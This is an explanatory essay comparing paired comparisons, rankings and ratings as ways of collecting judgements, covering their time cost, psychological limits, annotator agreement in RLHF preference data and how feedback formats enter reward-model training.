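A format with quick individual judgements can still take a long time to produce a ranking, because it may need many of them. It therefore helps to distinguish the effort per judgement, the number of judgements, and the total effort needed for a ranking of a given precision. Researchers most often measure the effort per judgement, usually by timing answers, but anyone who pays judges by the hour needs to know the total.

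### The cost of ranking fifteen answers

Suppose a school wants to rank 15 short answers of similar quality. The times per answer in this table are examples, not measurements.

| Format | Seconds per answer | Answers to cover everything once | Time | Answers for equal precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 12 | 105 | 21 min | 105 | 21 min |
| Triads | 25 | 35 | 14 min 35 s | 45 | 18 min 45 s |
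| Ratings | 15 | 15 | 3 min 45 s | 67 | 16 min 45 s |

A single pair takes the least time to judge, but the full set of pairs takes the longest. However, each answer appears in 14 pairs and gets only one rating. The last two columns correct for this with the earlier figures for closely matched items, counting a triad as 2⅓ pairs and, if judging an answer within a comparison is as noisy as rating it, a rating as 1.57 pairs. This narrows the gap, but ratings still take the least time. Pairs would match them if judging an answer within a comparison were about 11% less noisy than rating it, or if judges used the scale so differently that ratings became noisier.

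The experiment with Chinese paintings shows the same pattern in real data. The experts spent 108 hours on paired judgements and 7 hours on ratings, or about 8.5 seconds per paired judgement and 6.7 seconds per rating. Most of the difference in total time came from the number of judgements, which was 12 times as large for pairs.

### Why a single rating can be hard

To rate an answer 4 out of 5, a judge needs a standard for a 4 and has to keep it constant for the whole session. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments that tested how well people can do this with simple sensations. In one, listeners gave each tone a number according to its pitch. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three, but they often did when there were five or more.

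Miller expressed the limit in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. Listeners managed about 2.5 bits for pitch, which is about six tones, and 2.3 bits for loudness. The average over all the qualities he reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about six categories (he gives 6.5). He remarked that psychologists' use of seven-point scales therefore seemed fairly sound, at least for pitch. In an experiment on judging the position of a pointer between two marks, people conveyed about as much information when they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 as when they could use only the positions that occurred.

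These limits apply to items that differ in one respect. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, compared with 10 to 15 positions along a line. Exam answers differ in many respects, so a judge may be able to recognise far more than seven of them. These experiments did not test whether the limit returns when the judge has to sum up each answer in one number.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, argue that people identify items without using any lasting standard. Two neighbouring tones that are easy to tell apart when heard together may be hard to name within a larger set, and spreading the tones further apart hardly helps. In their model, a person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, then adds it to the previous item's correct label. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two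 steps higher, the person answers 6.

The model accounts for a common pattern of errors, in which answers lean towards the previous item and away from earlier ones. If exam marking works the same way, a teacher who has just read a terrible answer will mark the next one slightly too low and the one after that slightly too high. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong effects of preceding items when people sorted items into categories, a task closer to rating than naming tones is.

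Other psychologists dispute the explanation. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts people's answers but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which they said the model could not predict without failing elsewhere. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this but underestimates the effect. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to state the difference between each line and the previous one. People did this poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from their errors in naming lines. Guest and colleagues think people are more likely to compare each item with examples stored in memory, but they call the matter contentious. Stewart and Matthews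 (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that even a relative model requires some lasting knowledge of the categories when the items are unevenly spaced.

Both sides agree that recent items influence answers. But the experimenters usually told people the correct label after each answer, which nobody can do for a preference, so applying the results to ratings of taste is an inference. That inference is still a good reason to show each judge the items in a different random order, so that the same item doesn't always follow a terrible one.

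### Why pairs can be hard too

In a paired comparison, the judge does not need to keep a constant standard but still has to remember the first text while reading the second. Comparing all 105 pairs of 15 answers takes 210 readings, unless the judge remembers some of the answers from earlier pairs.

When texts are so long that reading takes up nearly all the time, comparing a pair takes about twice as long as rating one text. If the items are closely matched and each look at an item is equally noisy in both methods, pairs then take about 3.1 times as long as ratings to reach the same accuracy. For the two methods to take the same time, each look would have to be 44% less noisy in a comparison than in a rating.

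Close pairs also take the longest to decide. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites experiments in which people chose more slowly when their preference was weaker. Adaptive selection favors close pairs, so it probably makes each choice slower, which offsets some of the effort it saves.

### Completion times

Some of the best timings come from judgements of photographs. In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) showed 56 students photographs of 82 men. The students rated each man's strength from 1 to 7 and also chose the stronger man in 82 pairs. Each photograph appeared in two pairs, and the pairs were split evenly between two blocks. The order of the two tasks varied between students.

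Students took an average of 0.64 seconds to answer for pairs and 1.00 seconds for ratings, so pairs took 36% less time. The abstract says "2/3 quicker", probably because pairs took about two thirds as long. But students had already looked at the photographs for two seconds before the question appeared. Counting those two seconds, the times are 2.64 and 3.00 seconds, and pairs took only 12% less time. Clark and colleagues conclude from the speed that people found pairs easier, but they did not ask the students.

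They also suggest that paired comparisons need only half as many people as ratings. Scores from 28 students' choices correlated with the men's grip strength about as well as ratings from all 56 students did (0.41 and 0.40). But those 28 students saw every photograph twice, so the total number of viewings was the same. The estimate also rests on small differences, since halving the number of raters lowered their correlation only from 0.40 to 0.37. Still, the 28 students' choices took less than half the total time of the 56 students' ratings, so pairs may save effort overall when people can take in both items at a glance.

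In *Evaluating Preference Collection Methods for Interactive Ranking Analytics*, Kuhlman, Schoenhagen and colleagues (2019) let people decide how much to do. They recruited 144 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of three ways of entering preferences about American colleges: dragging colleges into an ordered list, into bins marked high, medium and low, or into ordered pairs. A program then used their answers to rank every college in the dataset. The table gives the averages from Kuhlman's *Ranking for Decision Making* (2020).

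| Format | People | Time entering preferences | Colleges added | Pairs the answers imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 49 | 3.2 min | 18.6 | 401 |
| Three bins | 45 | 3.9 min | 69.9 | 2,185 |
| Pairs | 50 | 3.6 min | 12.7 | 4.5 |

The formats differed significantly in how much data they produced, but not in how long people spent on them. People could stop whenever they liked and expected about the same pay however long they worked, so the times may reflect how long they were willing to spend rather than how demanding each format was. The count of 2,185 pairs exaggerates the advantage of bins. Sorting 90 colleges equally into three bins implies 2,700 pairs but takes only 90 decisions, and one college in the wrong bin puts many pairs in the wrong order.

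Kuhlman concludes that bins offer the best trade-off between effort and data. Bins are close to a three-point rating scale with the other items in view, so this result favours a kind of rating. The study measured time and the number of actions, and asked people whether they could easily express their preferences. Their answers did not differ significantly between formats. The study did not include a workload questionnaire or test which format produced the most accurate ranking.

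### Asking people about their workload

The time a task takes does not always match how hard people find it. In the experiment by Iacovou and colleagues, pairs took longer than triads or sets of four, but people did not find them harder.

In *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2017) directly tested the cognitive load of two ways to assess the probability and severity of security threats. People either rated each threat separately or weighed threats against each other. Weighing threats against each other neither raised agreement nor lowered cognitive load, although the researchers had expected it to do both.

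This is evidence against a demanding kind of paired comparison. The judges had to say how much greater one threat was than another, on a scale from Saaty's method, rather than choose the greater one. They also made the smallest number of comparisons that could link all the threats, so there were no extra answers to offset a mistake. A simple choice might have been easier, and more comparisons might have raised agreement, though they would have taken more work.

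In the NASA task load index, a workload questionnaire, people rate a task on six aspects, such as mental demand and frustration. The full version also has them compare the aspects in 15 pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, but researchers often leave this part out. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) found that the full version slightly increased people's workload, and that frustration with the procedure explained this better than the extra time. Because the full version adds pairs to the ratings instead of replacing them, the result does not show whether comparing pairs or giving ratings is more frustrating.

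### Fatigue, drop-out and larger sets

Long sessions give judges practice but also tire them. In *The effect of trial repetition and problem size* (Bureš, Ponce and colleagues, 2019), students compared criteria for choosing a car, such as price, colour and fuel consumption. For each pair, they rated how much more important one criterion was than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. They began with three criteria and worked up to ten, then did the series twice more. Each series contained 164 comparisons, for a total of 492.

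The researchers excluded 91 of the 198 enrolled students, nearly half, because their work was unfinished, incomplete or incorrect. They do not report how many students gave up and how many made mistakes. No group used ratings, so the figure cannot show that paired comparisons make more people quit than ratings do.

Before the second series, Bureš and colleagues explained to the students what inconsistency was and asked them to minimise it. Between the first and third series, inconsistency on the main measure fell by 0.17 standard deviations for sets of three to five criteria and rose by 0.18 for sets of six to ten. Tiredness could explain the rise, since the larger sets always came last in a series, but the researchers did not test for it. They suggest that a nine-point scale was too coarse for so many criteria. Kingsley's students, who only had to choose the item they preferred, became more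 consistent over 155 choices.

The experiment also shows that it is hard to tell whether people become less consistent as options are added, because the result depends on the measure. The consistency index, which is 0 when all the stated ratios fit together and higher when they conflict more, was 0.56 standard deviations higher for ten criteria than for three in the first series. The consistency ratio divides this index by the average for random answers about the same number of criteria. Measured by this ratio, the students were less inconsistent with ten criteria than with three in the first series, and there was no significant difference in the other two series.

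Asking fewer questions is the surest way to reduce the burden. *Specialists' knowledge and cognitive stress in making pairwise comparisons* (Libório, Ekel and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 8.0 and the time by a factor of 7.8, so the time per comparison barely changed. These figures measure only the number of comparisons and the time they took, although the paper describes the benefit as lower cognitive stress.

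### What a fast answer means

Speed is an ambiguous measure of effort. A judge may answer quickly because the choice is easy, or because they are taking a shortcut, such as always clicking the left-hand item or picking the longer text. Such shortcuts would make a format look efficient while producing worse data.

Some researchers instead treat the time as information about the strength of a preference. They often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a judge accumulates evidence for A or B until it reaches a threshold. If *v* is the strength of the preference for A and *a* is the threshold, then for one standard version of the model

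$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{average decision time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The table shows some examples with a threshold of 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices differ more than response times do between two weak preferences of different strengths. When both preferences are strong, the choices are nearly identical, but people take 31% less time to choose when the preference is stronger. Response times could therefore help estimate distances when the results are lopsided, where the Bradley-Terry model's estimates are poor.

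*Preference Learning with Response Time* cites earlier work in which combining response times with choices required substantially less data than using choices alone. It also proposes a way to estimate preferences that is not biased by small errors in the response-time model. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models and discusses complications in the link between response time and strength of preference. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes a similar link in its model.

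The formula covers only the time spent deciding. If two texts take three minutes to read, a half-second difference in decision time is hard to detect. Cautious people also have higher thresholds and take longer over everything, so researchers should compare each person's times with that person's other times.

Response times cannot rule out shortcuts either. Someone who always clicks on the left will answer every pair quickly, and the model will incorrectly infer strong preferences. Researchers can catch this by checking whether the person slows down when the items are close. The check fails for someone who always picks the longer text, because they will also slow down when the two texts are similar in length.

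## Human feedback collected to train AI models

AI developers choose between the same formats as examiners and market researchers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use annotators' judgements of a model's outputs to train a reward model, which then guides the original model's training. Most of these judgements are paired comparisons, on which annotators often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

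### From video clips to graded comparisons

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips in which a computer program attempted a task, such as controlling a simulated robot, and asked which attempt was better. Two years later, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text and had people pick the best of four continuations of an opening text. They had to read the opening before judging any continuation, so choosing among four made better use of that reading time than choosing between two.

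For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers implies an order for each of 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on such pairs. As with triads, the pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence.

Also in 2022, Anthropic's annotators compared pairs of texts on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers reduced each rating to a choice between the two texts before training the reward model, discarding the strength of the preference.

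### Current practice

Comparisons are still the usual training data in 2026, and Lambert describes ratings mainly as additional information. According to him, the most common task is a graded comparison, for example with five options from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". He calls this a Likert scale, although it measures the difference between two answers rather than the quality of either. AI researchers also often call a paired comparison a "ranking", even though it involves only two answers.

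Ordinary users supply feedback too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers to choose between, and visitors to the public website Arena can compare two models or declare a tie. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect a two-point rating of a single answer. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures and records which one the user selects.

Developers can also create comparisons without asking people, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one, or by using another AI model as the annotator. They can also turn ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, paired the highest-rated answer to each request with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The preferred answer in such data only has to be better than the alternative, so it may not be good.

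Annotators usually compare answers from the model being trained, or from a closely related one, because this makes the comparisons more useful for training. The two answers are therefore often similar, and agreement tends to be low on closely matched pairs. Lambert, for example, was asked to choose between two ChatGPT answers with nearly the same content.

A small contract with a data company to collect human preference data may cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a new batch each week. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Little of this work is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Most of the reliability figures below come from smaller research datasets, so they may not hold for the data behind the leading commercial models.

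### How often annotators agree

Three papers that used paired comparisons with ties allowed report agreement rates from about 63% to nearly 80%: *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) and *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically.

| Source | Task | Whose answers were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
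| Bansal and colleagues | 500 pairs of answers from the language model Alpaca-7B | One person's and the majority of three others' | 62.7%* |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 209 pairs of answers from the language model Baichuan2-13B | Trained staff's and outside annotators' | 70% |
| *TaP* | Answers from two language models to 300 prompts | Different annotators' | Nearly 80% |

*Counts half a point when only one side chose "equal".

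The answers, the annotators and the scoring all differed between 2023 and 2025, so these figures can't establish whether agreement improved. The half points also raise the score in the first row considerably. If the single annotator had guessed, choosing "equal" and each answer as often as the majority did, the score would have been about 55%, only about 8 points below the reported 62.7%.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, the trained staff and the outside annotators preferred opposite answers in only 4.5% of cases, so most of their disagreements were about whether the answers differed enough to record a preference. A forced choice would have turned these disagreements into agreements or opposite preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the trained staff 64% of the time and with the outside annotators only 44%, so a developer who checks an AI annotator against people may get quite different results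 depending on which people they ask.

Pooled answers are much more stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has people compare different ways of placing advertising in chatbot answers, reports a split-half reliability of 0.966 when the advertising is unlabelled and 0.975 when it is labelled. Training data seldom allow this much pooling because typical datasets have only a few annotators per item, such as three (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). A reward model must therefore average out errors across different requests and answers.

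Agreement on ratings varies even more widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. This is unusually high, well above the 0.62 reached by the experts who rated Chinese paintings. Responses that range from excellent to useless or very specific scoring rules could produce a correlation of 0.967, but it should not be taken as typical of ratings.

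In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. The correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Their ratings were within one point of each other about 80% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both had chosen at random, with each of the five levels equally likely.

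### The same question three days later

Few researchers who collect this kind of feedback ask the same person the same question twice. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Participants supplied requests from their ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each request, one written with access to their personal information and one without. On a five-point scale, they rated one answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or the two as about the same.

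Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. The table shows how often they preferred the same answer again, whether or not the strength of the preference had changed.

| First answer | Comparisons | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

A retest rate of 68% implies that people are more consistent than it might seem, because both answers can be wrong. As in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, two answers agree if both match the person's usual preference or if neither does. If each answer matches it with probability *p*, then

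$$\text{retest agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If *p* is 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On this model, a single answer matches the person's usual choice about 80% of the time. The figure is about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

This estimate is rough because the sample is very small. Even if the 75 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the retest rate would run from about 57% to 79%, which puts *p* between 0.69 and 0.88. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences goes in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

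The model also doesn't allow for ties. Someone who first preferred A and later chose "about the same" counts as inconsistent but has not reversed their preference. If half of the 24 inconsistent answers were of this kind, people would have reversed their preference in only 16% of the comparisons, and *p* would be about 0.89 when they chose a side.

The 68% could mean that every answer was equally unreliable, or that people had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and guessed in the other 64%. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to repeat each comparison more than once. The difference matters for training because in the second case most of the data would carry no information about what people want.

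In response to these results, the researchers trained and tested their main model only on comparisons in which one answer was rated "much better". This fits the evidence, which is slight. It also shows that graded comparisons can be useful even when a reward model is trained only on simple choices, because the grades help a developer decide which choices to trust.

### Ratings that change on repetition

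One person's repeated ratings can also vary widely. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored the same or very similar material more than once on a scale up to 100. They used PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful a request is.

One PRISM participant scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a paraphrase of that request.

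These examples are extreme. Overall, Ghafouri and colleagues report a difference of at least 15 points in 19.9% of the PRISM cases and 35.7% of the PluriHarms cases. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it includes pairs in which one request is more harmful than the other and the scores should differ. When the requests had the same meaning, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. A 15-point difference is also less than one step on a five-point scale stretched from 0 to 100, where each step is 25 points.

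The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The reported average difference across all cases is 23.7 points. If 80% of the differences were below 15, the other 20% would have to average at least about 58 points, yet the exact repeats among them averaged only 35.

By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, no repeated rating changed by more than one point on the five-point scale, even though the two responses appeared in reverse order the second time. The task probably explains part of the difference, because whether two texts are similar is a narrower question than how good or harmful a text is. None of these studies repeated both paired comparisons and ratings of the same items, so they don't show which format is more repeatable.

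Asking annotators the same question more than once can also help developers monitor them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this method with checking annotators' answers against an expert's. Its mathematical analysis favours repetition across a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are almost evenly split. On such questions, a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert but should still give the same answer each time. Repetition cannot catch an annotator who consistently follows a shortcut.

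### When ratings and choices disagree

Ratings and paired choices should favour the same answers if both measure the same preferences. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers from Alpaca-7B, in 500 pairs. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item. The researchers pooled three of the four judgements, then converted the ratings into paired choices.

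| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. In three quarters of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other favoured an answer. When both formats favoured an answer, they favoured the same one 66% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the human disagreement rate as 58%, but that is the AI annotator's rate.

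Different people used the two formats, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if everyone had used the same one. Ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, if a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement, as it does in the paper's measure of agreement between annotators. Within the paired format, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By this rough comparison, changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The format may still have had some effect, because pooled answers contain less noise than one person's and should agree more often. But the 59.4% is weak evidence that ratings and choices measure different things.

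GPT-3.5, used as an AI annotator, gave both ratings and choices for about 42,000 pairs, and the two disagreed in 58% of them. Differences between annotators cannot be the reason, because the same model gave both. Frequent ties contributed, as they did with people, but two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties would have disagreed only slightly more often, in 62% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed in 50% of pairs.

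Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw two answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. When converted into choices, these ratings disagreed with the ratings of single answers in 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. If so, seeing a second answer matters more than whether people reply with a number or a choice. This is plausible, but this test also lacks a measure of how often two sets of single-answer ratings would disagree with each other.

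Annotators' explanations suggest some possible reasons why ratings and comparisons disagree. In one case, the people who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them marked the denser one down. But in an example from the abstract, raters favoured density and the people comparing answers cared more about accuracy, so the explanations do not support a general rule. The researchers also found that answers were closer in quality when the two formats disagreed, as would be expected if ordinary noise caused many of the disagreements.

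In a convincing replication, the same people would use each format twice. Researchers could then compare the disagreement between formats with the disagreement within each format.

### Evaluating a model in the format that trained it

The feedback format can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its paired choices. Alpaca then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and paired choices. The table shows how much the selection raised Alpaca's win rate, with ties counted as half a win.

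| Feedback used to train the reward model | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Each format favoured the reward model trained on the same format. Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency, and they found a similar pattern when GPT-3.5 did the judging. In the human results, the evidence is stronger for paired choices, which put the choice-trained model ahead by 5.9 points, than for ratings, which put the ratings-trained model ahead by 0.7. A win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead means very little. The human results therefore show that paired choices gave the choice-trained model an advantage that ratings did not detect, but they do not clearly show that each format favours its own model.

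Ties may explain some of this, because two answers that both score 6 count as half a win each, which pulls win rates towards 50% and makes real differences look smaller. A developer who compares two ways of collecting feedback should still evaluate the resulting models in both formats, because the choice of format may determine which method wins.

### Ratings bunched at the extremes

Annotators do not always use all the levels of a scale. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, wanted to train a model to ask good questions about scientific papers. In a pilot, they scored questions from 1 to 5 on three criteria: how much thought a question demanded, whether it cited evidence from the paper, and whether it dealt with the paper's actual content. After a quarter of the planned annotations, over 85% of the scores were 1 or 5. The main study used a yes-or-no score for each criterion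 instead.

If the scores were split evenly between the two ends, two questions chosen at random would tie on a criterion about 37% of the time, compared with 20% if all five levels were equally common. The bunched scores would therefore distinguish fewer pairs of questions. But this does not show that rating scales fail in general. The annotators were the paper's authors, and the criteria are nearly yes-or-no, such as whether a question refers to something specific in the paper, so scores of 1 and 5 may have been accurate.

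Ratings can also bunch at one end. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of the ratings were above the middle of the seven-point scale. People gave many answers a 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 less than 5% of the time. People who rate most answers 6 or 7 have little room left to rate an excellent answer above a good one. A paired comparison could still record that difference if the annotators can see it.

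### Error, taste and the absence of an opinion

Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they like different things. Saravanan and colleagues' method uses retests to help separate these causes. If each choice matches the person's own preference 80% of the time, a person asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time. Two people also agree 68% of the time if everyone prefers Moon answer A to B, but only 53% of the time if 30% prefer B. The measured retest rate of 68% and agreement rates of 63% to 80% come from different tasks, so they can't be compared in this way.

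Jiang and colleagues collected unusually detailed data on disagreement by having 25 people judge each item. They used requests with many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The annotators rated 750 answers from 1 to 5 and made graded comparisons of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgements. They often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their judgements were spread almost evenly over all the options.

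Differences in taste would naturally explain such a split, since there is no correct metaphor. But 25 people who each answer once could also be guessing between two metaphors they like equally. Without repeated answers, we can't tell these explanations apart. If their tastes do differ, the majority's preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the scores of language models, reward models and AI judges tracked average human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. They conclude that these systems do not handle differences in preference well. That may be right, but the drop in correlation is not enough to show it, because the correlation would probably fall anyway. Among answers of similar quality, small errors in a model's scores are large compared with the real differences, and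 when people disagree more, the average of 25 ratings is less certain.

Ghafouri and colleagues add two causes besides ordinary mistakes and taste. Some people have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, as the participant who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably did. Others interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive. Both can give the same answers every time they are asked, so a retest would not reveal the problem. The researchers would have to ask the annotators what they meant, or look for patterns in how different groups apply the same criterion.

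More annotators help with random mistakes, and clearer instructions help with differing interpretations. Neither removes a real difference in taste, and a developer who treats that difference as error will train the model to please the majority. Discarding answers from people with no opinion is hard to do safely. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average.

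Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency and not just noise. The scale may partly explain this pattern. Someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 will seem consistent because the scores have little room to vary, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can move in either direction. Filtering by consistency would then favour the harshest annotators, whether or not they judged more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

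## Experiments on training with different feedback formats

Unreliable answers do harm only if they make the trained model worse, which depends partly on how developers turn the answers into a reward model. Few experiments measure the effect on the trained model, and several of them use a computer program instead of human judges.

### A loss for each format

A reward is the score a reward model assigns to an answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit the judges' feedback. Each feedback format has its own loss. In the table, $r_A$ is the reward for answer A, and $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

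| Feedback | Loss |
|---|---|
| A over B | $-\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ |
| A over B, with strength *m* as a margin | $-\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B-m)$ |
| A over B, with strength *m* as a weight | $-m\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ |
| Ranking A-B-C | $\ln(1+e^{r_B-r_A}+e^{r_C-r_A})+\ln(1+e^{r_C-r_B})$ |
| Rating of *s* for A | $(r_A-s)^2$ |

The loss for paired comparisons comes from the Bradley-Terry model. It is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. The loss for rankings likewise comes from the Plackett-Luce model, with one more term for each place added to the list. Many developers instead split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. For ratings, developers use ordinary regression, which brings each reward as close as possible to the judge's score.

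The losses for pairs and rankings depend only on differences between the rewards for answers to the same request, so these rewards, like other latent values estimated from paired choices, have no fixed zero. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on pairs and others on ratings. On a standard test, their best pair-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. Rewards from the ratings-trained models usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard therefore needs ratings.

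### Random errors and shared errors

If careful annotators choose A over B 90% of the time but 20% of the labels flip at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The fitted gap between the two rewards falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A is still ahead, as it would be for any flip rate below 50%. The table shows the effect on other pairs.

| A's true share | Share with 20% of labels flipped | True gap | Fitted gap |
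|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Large gaps shrink the most. With this much noise, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, however bad the losing answer is. The uneven shrinkage matters because developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A weaker penalty would make up for gaps that all shrank by the same factor, but no single adjustment can restore gaps that shrank by different factors.

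Random errors also make labeling cost more. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many to compare closely matched answers with the same precision. With enough extra labels, though, the developer can still find the order of the answers.

Collecting more labels doesn't help when annotators err in the same direction. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 in log-odds, so it should win 62% of the time, but annotators' preference for length adds 1.0 to the long answer's score. The short answer then wins only 38% of the time. Going from a thousand labels to a million would make the estimate of that 38% more precise, but the long answer would still rank first.

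The lasting effect of a habit that annotators share depends on what the reward model can detect. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written the second answer more often, or people may favour what they read last. If people do favour the last answer, randomising the order would turn that habit into random error, because a reward model that scores one answer at a time has no information about position. It can detect length, so it will learn to reward long answers if annotators favour them, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done.

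### The argument that order is not enough

Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives answers that are better by 0.1 on nine requests and worse by 5 on the tenth. It wins 90% of paired comparisons, but its answers are worse by 0.41 on average.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only the order of answers to each request can always find the best model. For example, two developers might have to choose between the same two models, one better at a medical question and the other at writing a letter. The developers agree on this, but one cares more about medicine and the other about letters. Their paired data are identical, so any such method will give them both the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

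Training involves trade-offs between requests. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 requests while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from paired choices without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the requests rose.

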